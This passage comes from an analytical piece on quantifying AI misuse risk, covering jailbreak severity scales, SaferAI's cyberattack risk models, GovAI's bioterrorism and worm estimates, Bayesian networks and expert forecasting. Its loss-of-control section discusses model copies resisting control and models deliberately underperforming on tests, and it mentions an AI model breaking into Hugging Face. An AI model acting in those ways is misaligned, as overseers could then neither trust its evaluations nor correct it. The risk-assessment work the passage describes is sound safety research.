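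Testers use the pathways to decide what to test, and assessors use the results to revise the pathways. For example, if a model could get at sensitive information, analysis suggests possible routes and tests show which ones work. Assessors also use existing evidence from benchmarks and red-teaming. They choose the bands using reference scales with examples, and record their assumptions and reasons. The workbook then combines the estimates for all the assessed risks into a report card, which decision-makers consider alongside other evidence and their criteria for acceptable risk.

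The written reasons are a clear improvement on OpenAI's "holistic judgment". The bands still rest on judgement wherever data are missing, so Wisakanto and colleagues are right to ask for wide ones, even though they call the results "quantified absolute risk estimates".

Long pathways make the ranges much wider. Suppose an event requires three steps, each with a probability of 1–10%, and would cause $10–100 billion of damage. The expected harm could range from $10,000 to $100 million, a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the range that contains the answer 90% of the time spans a factor of about 80. But an assessor who overrates criminals' skill at one step will probably overrate it at the next, and then the errors add up. Splitting a probability into steps therefore helps only if assessors can judge the steps better than the whole, for instance because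 crime statistics exist for one of them.

A report card's total is also likely to depend mostly on a few entries. If it lists 100 risks with expected harms of $1–10 million each and one of $1–10 billion, the large one contributes about 90% of the total. Moving that risk by one band changes the total about ten times as much as moving all the others one band in the same direction.

### Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

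A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model past its safeguards. The people who find one often disagree with the developer about how serious it is. FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in FAR.AI's experience, the labs listen but contest the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

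In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira calls the scale "CVSS-style", after the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage the attack would do, and sorts the scores into the bands None, Low, Medium, High and Critical.

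Anthropic had published a draft of its own in the summer, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes that draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The Forum's version may differ from it, but the draft shows in detail how such a scale can work. An assessor scores four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
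- Breadth: how many kinds of task or target it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the sum into a level from 0 to 4, using the same five names as CVSS. Anthropic intends each level to be "several times more serious than the last". A Critical jailbreak is three levels above a Low one, so it would be 27 times as serious if "several" means three and 1,000 times as serious if it means ten. The draft's scale therefore resembles a logarithmic one, but it has no fixed ratio between levels and no unit of harm.

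When an assessor adds points, one more point for discoverability offsets one less for capability gain. This is right only if a point on either axis multiplies the danger by about the same factor, which someone would have to check against real attacks. Adding also fails when a jailbreak offers an attacker nothing new. Such a jailbreak is harmless even if it is famous and easy to use, but the assessor would still add points for it on the other axes. The draft has a separate rule for this case, under which scoring stops and the level is 0 if the capability gain is 0.

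Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, or it has already yielded something dangerous, such as a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. A developer therefore can't use a final judgement to lower an inconvenient result, although it could still choose low scores at the start.

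Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Comparing jailbreaks with what other tools can do makes sense for deciding which one to fix first. As with Amazon's threshold, though, a falling level doesn't mean that attackers as a whole have become less dangerous.

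None of the levels is a probability. Resilient Cyber also looks for lessons in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given software flaw within 30 days. That system learns from a large record of past attacks. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need developers to share records of which ones criminals have used.

### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

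The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss when to use numbers and when to use words. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with safeguards attached in advance. A developer would place a system in a tier before training, based on a forecast of its capabilities, and reassess it at set points until after release.

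The group preferred numbers wherever modelling is possible. In one of its examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Where numbers are not possible, it said developers should define tiers by scenarios, or by capabilities if that fails too. The preference for numbers is not surprising, because the group includes Murray, Wisakanto and Schuett, who have all published work on estimating AI risk or setting limits on it.

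Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good place to start using numbers. Insurers and security teams have long experience of the risk, which provides a baseline, and reporting systems record many attacks. They also expect AI to cause minor damage before major damage, because attackers will exploit weak systems before well-protected ones. Limited incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have come first, but by August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. There may therefore be little time after the early incidents to improve the estimates.

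The group suggests that developers get information about who might misuse a model from government AI security institutes, which are often better placed to find out. A shared unit would also let regulators add up the risks from all companies, which matters because the public faces them all at once.

The group thought numbers were unsuitable where the error bars would be "unacceptably large". The possible outcomes of losing control of an AI vary so much that their severity is hard to estimate, and the group considered damage to fundamental rights inherently qualitative. The argument about rights is more convincing, because people disagree about what the unit would be. Wide error bars are a weaker reason to give up numbers, because replacing a range with a word doesn't remove the uncertainty. If a range spans two tiers, a developer could always use the upper end, much as OpenAI treats a threshold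 as crossed if it can't rule out that it has been.

To set scenario-based tiers, developers would choose representative harmful scenarios. The top tier would correspond to a scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers to partial versions of the harm. This could work for damage to public debate, which builds up gradually and leaves signs along the way, but it would work badly for an engineered pandemic, which might go from no harm to severe harm without a partial stage.

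The Oxford group treats capability tiers as a last resort, for risks that fit neither of the other methods. Most AI companies use tiers for every risk they rate, including cyberattacks, where the group thought numbers were most likely to work.

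## Calculating risk from the steps of a scenario

Cyberattacks are also where researchers have tried numbers in most detail. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, divides an attack into factors that experts can estimate separately. Murray and colleagues then multiply them:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

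An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, so the probability of success is also a product:

probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the probability of completing the second step for attackers who have already completed the first, and so on. Attackers who complete the first step are probably more skilled than average, so they have a better chance at the second. If experts instead gave the success rate of all attackers at each step, the product would usually be too low.

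### A worked example

Take an invented type of attack with three steps, before and after criminals start using AI:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Step 2 succeeds | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.25 |
| Step 3 succeeds | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
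| **Expected harm per year** | **$20 million** | **$86.4 million** | **× 4.3** |

Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success produce 100 successful attacks. With AI, 2,400 attempts with an 18% chance produce 432. None of the underlying factors rises by more than 60%, so someone rating the changes in words might call each one moderate, but together they more than quadruple the expected harm.

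*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack. It calls the rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" (1.8 in the example) and the rise in the number of attempts "volume uplift" (2.4).

Each factor's contribution to the increase is harder to work out. An extra 100 attackers add $10 million of harm if nothing else changes, but $28.8 million once the other factors have risen. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the changes. In the example, the number of attackers accounts for 28% of the rise (log 1.5 ÷ log 4.32), attempts per attacker for 32% and the probability of success for 40%.

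### SaferAI's method in six steps

Murray and colleagues first chose which attacks to model. They count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in the classifications they use. They kept types of attack that were realistic and historically common, removed near-duplicates, and included only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

They then listed the steps of each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network. They kept a step only if failing at it would end the attack. When attackers can try two routes to the same objective, the calculation uses the probability that at least one works. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, that probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

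Next they estimated a baseline, the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI. One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues calculate its baseline as follows:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The damage per attack consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Two sources support the 30%, but a survey found that 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data. Using 56% would raise the damage by about 18%. As a check, the team calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. The team considered this plausible.

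A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To see whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a reviewer who notices falsified figures may still miss honest errors.

In the fourth step, the team chose two benchmarks as risk indicators, the measurable signs from which experts would infer the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Both had tasks that the best models could not yet solve, so the team could also ask about future AI.

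In the fifth step, experts estimated how AI would change each factor. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they supposed that an AI could solve that task but nothing harder, then estimated every factor for criminals with full access to that AI. The small-firm ransomware scenario had ten factors, so it alone required 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts answered once, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then answered again.

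The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. This scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, the team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It fitted a curve to each expert's range for each factor. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the curve is:

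average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the AI-simulated experts), and the results form a distribution of expected harm. Drawing all the values from the same expert keeps any correlation between that expert's estimates, since someone pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others.

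The distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average harm per year, not how much harm varies from one year to the next. If 5% of the results are above $1 billion, the experts collectively give a 5% probability that the long-run average is that high, which is different from predicting a billion-dollar year every two decades. Producing Kaplan and Garrick's loss curve would require further estimates of how much harm varies between years and between attacks.

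### Results for nine cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. October 2025 was nearly a year before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

| Type of attack | Attackers | Risk with 2025 AI, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateurs | Higher (largest rise) |
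| Data theft using bought passwords | Individuals or very small groups | Higher |
| Breaking into firms to sell access | Individuals or very small groups | Higher |
| Overloading online services | Organised criminals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | Organised criminals | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | Organised criminals | Lower |
| Sabotage of smaller power utilities | Leading cyber institutions | Higher |
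| Sabotage of larger power utilities | Leading cyber institutions | Higher |
| Espionage | The most capable states | Lower |

The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical AI raised it further. These increases are weaker evidence than they appear because the team had selected attacks in which it expected AI to help. The differences between scenarios are more informative. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of change. The reasons generated by the AI-simulated experts were that more attempts attract more police attention and require more infrastructure.

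The two decreases may come partly from the method. The AI-simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for the number of attackers is 100 to 900, with 200 most likely. The average is then (100 + 800 + 900) ÷ 6 = 300. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 210 but gives a range of only 150 to 270, the average falls to 210, and the calculated risk falls by 30% despite the higher best guess. The same effect could hide part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

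For ransomware against small firms, the AI-simulated experts' distribution peaks at $103 million a year with 2025 AI and $196 million with the hypothetical AI. The middle 90% of results runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with 2025 AI and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with the hypothetical AI. The $103 million peak is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, which came from multiplying single values, because the peak of a lopsided distribution can be far below its average. The similar figures therefore do not mean that AI had no effect.

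The nine human experts, who estimated only this scenario, expected much larger increases than the AI-simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The AI-simulated estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, the expected harm would be 11 times smaller.

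Neither group was fully consistent. One human expert, perhaps overlooking the baseline, gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans' ranges widened as the AI became more capable, which makes sense for abilities nobody has seen yet, but the simulated experts' ranges followed no clear pattern.

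Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing attacks or defences to decide which deserve attention first. This is reasonable because a baseline error that affects both sides of a comparison cancels out. However, eight of the nine scenarios depend on AI-simulated experts, whose totals differed greatly from those of the human experts in the only scenario where the team could check them.

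### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, has published a simpler model of a rarer and deadlier kind of attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six factors:

- how many people there are in each of three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or technology, and 200 million others
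- the share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would be caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then supposes that an AI model passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that its help produces satisfactory attack plans. The estimates change as follows:

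| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs able to make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% |
| Others able to make a virus | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total number who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

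The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attack than biology PhDs. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of people in these groups who would attempt an attack, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million among science graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 per million among others. Nobody can measure rates this small directly, so Righetti based the model on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

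Dividing the 12,000 added deaths by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying that central estimate by the added probability would give about 21,000 added deaths. The figures differ because the totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, and the central values of lopsided distributions don't necessarily multiply to the central value of the result.

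This difference is small compared with the overall uncertainty. The 90% range for the yearly probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI, so the top of the baseline range is above the central estimate with AI. The sevenfold increase is somewhat more certain than either probability. The estimates for the number of deaths and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic are the same with and without AI, so errors in them cancel out in the ratio. The increase still depends on how much AI improves people's abilities and how many more people would attempt an attack.

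Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were that AI would raise the yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and the expected number of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

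Righetti values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such an AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's definition refers to harm that happens, whereas the $100 billion is an average over many years, nearly all of them without such an epidemic. Still, unlike a rating, the model lets a company that finds an uplift of 10 percentage points estimate how much risk this adds, and it lets a critic change one assumption and recalculate.

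The estimate covers only one route to harm and assumes that nobody responds with new safeguards. It leaves out attacks by states and weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Righetti estimates that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped attackers find new viruses.

### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect which. Each fact has a set of possible states, and the probabilities of those states depend on the facts whose arrows point to it. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks to organise its multiplication. Jackson and colleagues' report on cyber thresholds proposes using them to estimate the probability that AI has crossed a risk threshold, and to update that estimate when new evidence arrives.

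In a small invented network, evaluators think there is a 60% chance that a model's phishing messages are as good as a human expert's. The probability of a sharp rise in phishing is 50% if they are and 10% if they are not. The overall probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If a test shows that the messages are as good as an expert's, the probability of a sharp rise increases to 50%. The network also works in reverse. If phishing rises sharply before anyone has run the test, the probability that the messages match an expert's rises from 60% to 88% (0.30 ÷ 0.34).

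Jackson and colleagues start from a threshold described in words, which is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods rapidly, dramatically, or so much that defences cannot keep up. They use phishing to show how to break the threshold into measurable parts, such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work AI can automate, and how many attacks there are. The number of attacks could have four states, whose probabilities depend on, for example, how available AI tools are and how well phishing filters work.

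The evidence for these parts varies in quality. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, a largely automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click a link, about the same as human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. This comparison is directly relevant to what AI adds. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can explain only part of the growth. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products.

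One proposal for combining expert opinion with data is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, if an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30% and the evaluators give this estimate the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 6 successes in 20 attempts. If 40 of 80 real attempts later succeed, the updated estimate is 46 successes in 100, or 46%. The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate, but the evaluators have to decide how much weight it gets at the start.

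SaferAI's models produce a distribution of yearly damage in dollars, whereas the Berkeley network could give probabilities for states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". A 20% probability of "Intolerable" is only as clear as the definition of that word, so the result could still contain some of the vagueness that the network removes from the inputs.

The two projects are also at different stages. SaferAI filled in nine models, but simplified them so much that they cannot show everything a full network could, for example how success at one step changes the odds of success at another. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as an example to find candidate facts and arrows, and leave much of the building and validating of networks to future research. A full network could need many more estimates. If a fact with four states depends on three others with four states each, experts must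 consider 64 combinations and give three probabilities for each, or 192 in total. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be fairly small and to cover narrow questions.

They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation usually needs historical data. SaferAI's work weakens this argument, since its simulations run on a Bayesian network and use experts' estimates as well as records.

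### Linked factors and fixed defences

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Suppose half of the 200 attackers in the first example are skilled and make nine attempts a year, each with an 18% chance of success, while the other half make one attempt with a 2% chance. The averages are still five attempts and 10%, so the formula gives 100 successful attacks. The real number is 164, because the attackers who succeed most often also try most often. Experts can avoid this particular error by estimating the average success rate across all attempts instead of across attackers.

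Links that AI creates are harder to allow for. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will want to carry them out. In the worked example, if the number of attackers rose in proportion to the probability of success, there would be 360 instead of 300, and the expected harm would be $104 million instead of $86 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link. They could add it, but they kept the models simple, and experts would have to estimate each added link. Another option is to ask experts to estimate the total directly, so that they can allow for such reactions themselves.

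SaferAI's models also keep defences fixed while attackers improve. If defenders in the worked example used AI to push the success rate back down to 10%, the expected harm would be $48 million instead of $86 million. Murray and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they say the models can be extended. But slower adoption would only delay improvements in defence, so the assumption becomes less realistic the further into the future the models are applied. If nothing else is wrong with the results, those for the hypothetical AI are therefore more likely to be too high than those for 2025 AI models.

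The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. They leave out safeguards because jailbreaks still get past them, even in leading AI models. This makes the results less useful to a company deciding whether to release an AI model, because the company needs to know how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. Murray and colleagues suggest adding one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If safeguards stopped half of the attackers from getting any help, the increase in risk due to AI would be roughly halved.

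### Missing scenarios and poorly matched benchmarks

If nobody carries out a certain type of attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues recognise that estimating how many people would attempt something new is a different problem from estimating how much more often people will do something familiar.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that their preference for familiar attacks may be justified because new types probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. One of the new types that experts suggested was an attack carried out by an AI agent. Less than a year later, OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios covered this kind of attack, although one incident does not refute a claim about the share of total risk.

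The estimate for a scenario can also leave out rare disasters. If 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks each cause $200,000 of damage and one causes $1 billion, the average is about $1.2 million, six times the damage of a typical attack. An expert thinking of a typical attack would miss most of the harm. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The nine totals also don't add up to all cyber risk, because the team had to define each scenario narrowly enough for experts to estimate.

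The choice of benchmarks is another source of error. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, yet phishing showed the largest rise with 2025 AI. For ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, which might indicate how well criminals can encrypt a victim's data. Murray and colleagues admit this is a poor match and that the size of ransom payments probably has little to do with either benchmark. The experts therefore had to infer an AI's persuasiveness, or its effect on a negotiation, from its skill at technical tasks.

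Using several benchmarks for each factor would help, but with two benchmarks of five levels each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five levels. Murray and colleagues suggest combining the scores into a single underlying measure of ability. They would also like researchers to design benchmarks around the factors in risk models.

Tests of technical skill can't measure whether someone wants to attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers attacks that cause $100 billion of damage. It concludes that making these attacks easier for the most capable states would have an unclear effect on risk, because these states may already have the ability and fear retaliation or escalation. An expert who assumed that attempts by these states would rise in line with benchmark scores could greatly overestimate the danger.

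### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method can also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. They argue that loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They note that the baseline is different, because without AI there is no risk of losing control of it.

Counting actors and attempts is a bigger problem. Two hundred criminal gangs decide separately whether to attack, but a million copies of one AI model have the same training and may all have the same flaw. If the model has a 1% chance of a flaw that would make it resist control, the formula gives an average of 10,000 hostile copies. In reality, there would probably be either none or up to a million. The average is the same, but the second situation is much more dangerous, because the copies could act together and people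 might have no chance to learn from a few early failures.

Test scores may also be least reliable when they matter most, because a model could deliberately underperform. This would lower the estimate for every factor that depends on its scores. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such hidden ability would outweigh every other factor if they included it in their networks. They would then need to estimate how likely a model is to deceive its testers, and a benchmark score is poor evidence for that. SaferAI is now pursuing a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

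## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for probabilities

SaferAI and Righetti calculate risk from many separate estimates. A researcher can also ask people directly how likely a disaster is. To find out how much an AI capability would add to the risk, the researcher asks for the probability of the disaster and for its probability if an AI model reached a certain test result. The second answer, called a conditional forecast, connects a test to a risk without anyone having to count attackers or steps.

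### Epidemics and a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular result by early 2026. The median expert's answers included these:

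| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI capabilities.

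A person's conditional and unconditional answers have to fit together. As in the phishing network, the overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones:

P(epidemic) = P(result) × P(epidemic if result) + P(no result) × P(epidemic if no result)

Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if they see no risk otherwise. Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but most participants did expect AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

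By the experts' own figures, the estimate for 2028 should then have risen towards 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that it did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters and 47 experts to a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the institute began planning this survey in August 2025, months after o3's result.

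The two surveys asked different people, and some of the later participants may not have known about o3. People may also overestimate how much a test result would change their minds. When they imagine AI beating virologists within a year, they may picture a world where AI has advanced quickly in every way, and rate that world as dangerous. The real result came without such broad advances. A conditional forecast therefore doesn't isolate the danger from the tested ability itself.

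Parry and colleagues tied their questions to a randomised trial instead of a benchmark. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some novices could use AI, while others had only the internet. AI did not significantly help them, although most forecasters had expected it to. After learning this, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

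The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026 had different results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. These increases are smaller than in Righetti's model, where AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and the risk rose sevenfold. One reason may be that the survey counted accidental releases as well as attacks. Most laboratory accidents would happen whether or not AI helped novices, so including them makes the relative increase smaller.

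### Computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) considers worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion. Both worms used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits" because they spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker extensive control, and work against widely used software. Developing one is much harder than the rest of making a worm.

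GovAI ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute from July 2025 to January 2026. In each wave, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered after reading a draft of the report. They first assumed that AI would not improve further. They then assumed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI, without safeguards.

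Under that condition, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The condition is far more specific than "meaningful uplift", and a company could run the study it describes. But with about 20 respondents, replacing a few participants could have shifted the medians noticeably, and Halstead and Righetti advise readers to rely only on the order of magnitude.

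The threefold increase for worms and the fivefold increase for epidemics are not comparable, because the surveys started from different baselines. The biologists' 0.3% already included the AI progress they expected, while the worm survey's baseline left progress out, so its threefold increase measures the whole effect of the new ability. If the worm survey's baseline had been an ordinary forecast for 2026, including some chance of the ability appearing, the increase would have been smaller.

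The respondents also underestimated how soon the ability might arrive. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then proved much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti do not think the condition has been met, because nobody had released a model of this kind without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a downloadable version of Mythos would meet it. Until someone runs the study, deciding whether the condition holds is a judgement much like deciding whether a model is "High".

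The respondents thought that keeping the model closed, with safeguards, would reduce the risk, as would giving trusted defenders a four-month head start, but they disagreed widely about by how much. Some pointed out that skilled attackers could get around the safeguards, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

### Many small questions or one large one

Halstead and Righetti also calculated the risk step by step, using estimates of how many attackers could make a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. The result was roughly $1–10 billion a year in extra damage from the first major worm attack, which broadly agrees with the direct estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people had read the same draft. Few projects have used both methods, and researchers disagree about which is better.

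In an online discussion of their cyber models, SaferAI's researchers defended splitting the estimate into small steps. A commenter named Fabien thought experts would be more accurate if they received a full description of a new AI model and estimated the total yearly damage directly. They could then account for government intervention and for the reactions of attackers and defenders that SaferAI's formula leaves out. Fabien thought any one of these could change the answer a lot.

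The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien's best point, made in response, was that if experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers chose the formula for combining them, so the method hides the experts' disagreement inside a model that many of them might reject.

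SaferAI's best argument for narrow questions is that experts may disagree on a broad one only because they interpret it differently. When estimating total damage from ransomware, one expert may picture attacks on small firms and another an attack on a national payment system. Their estimates will differ even if they agree about both kinds of attack. With narrow questions, everyone considers the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. Unlike a single total, the answers also show which step contributes most to the risk, and so where a defence would help most.

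The researchers cited a textbook on elicitation that refers to studies published between 1988 and 1996, in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. They acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to their kind of model. They would like to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the total, and use the total to check the calculations, but they lacked the time and money.

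This seems the right plan, because a mismatch between an expert's total and the product of the steps would be informative. In the previous section's worked example, the steps multiply to $86 million a year. If an expert agreed with every step but put the total at $50 million, a follow-up question could show whether the expert was allowing for better defences or had misunderstood a factor. Until someone makes such comparisons, Fabien's case is stronger for estimating the size of a risk and SaferAI's for finding its causes.

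### A 10% catastrophe and a 0.3% catastrophe

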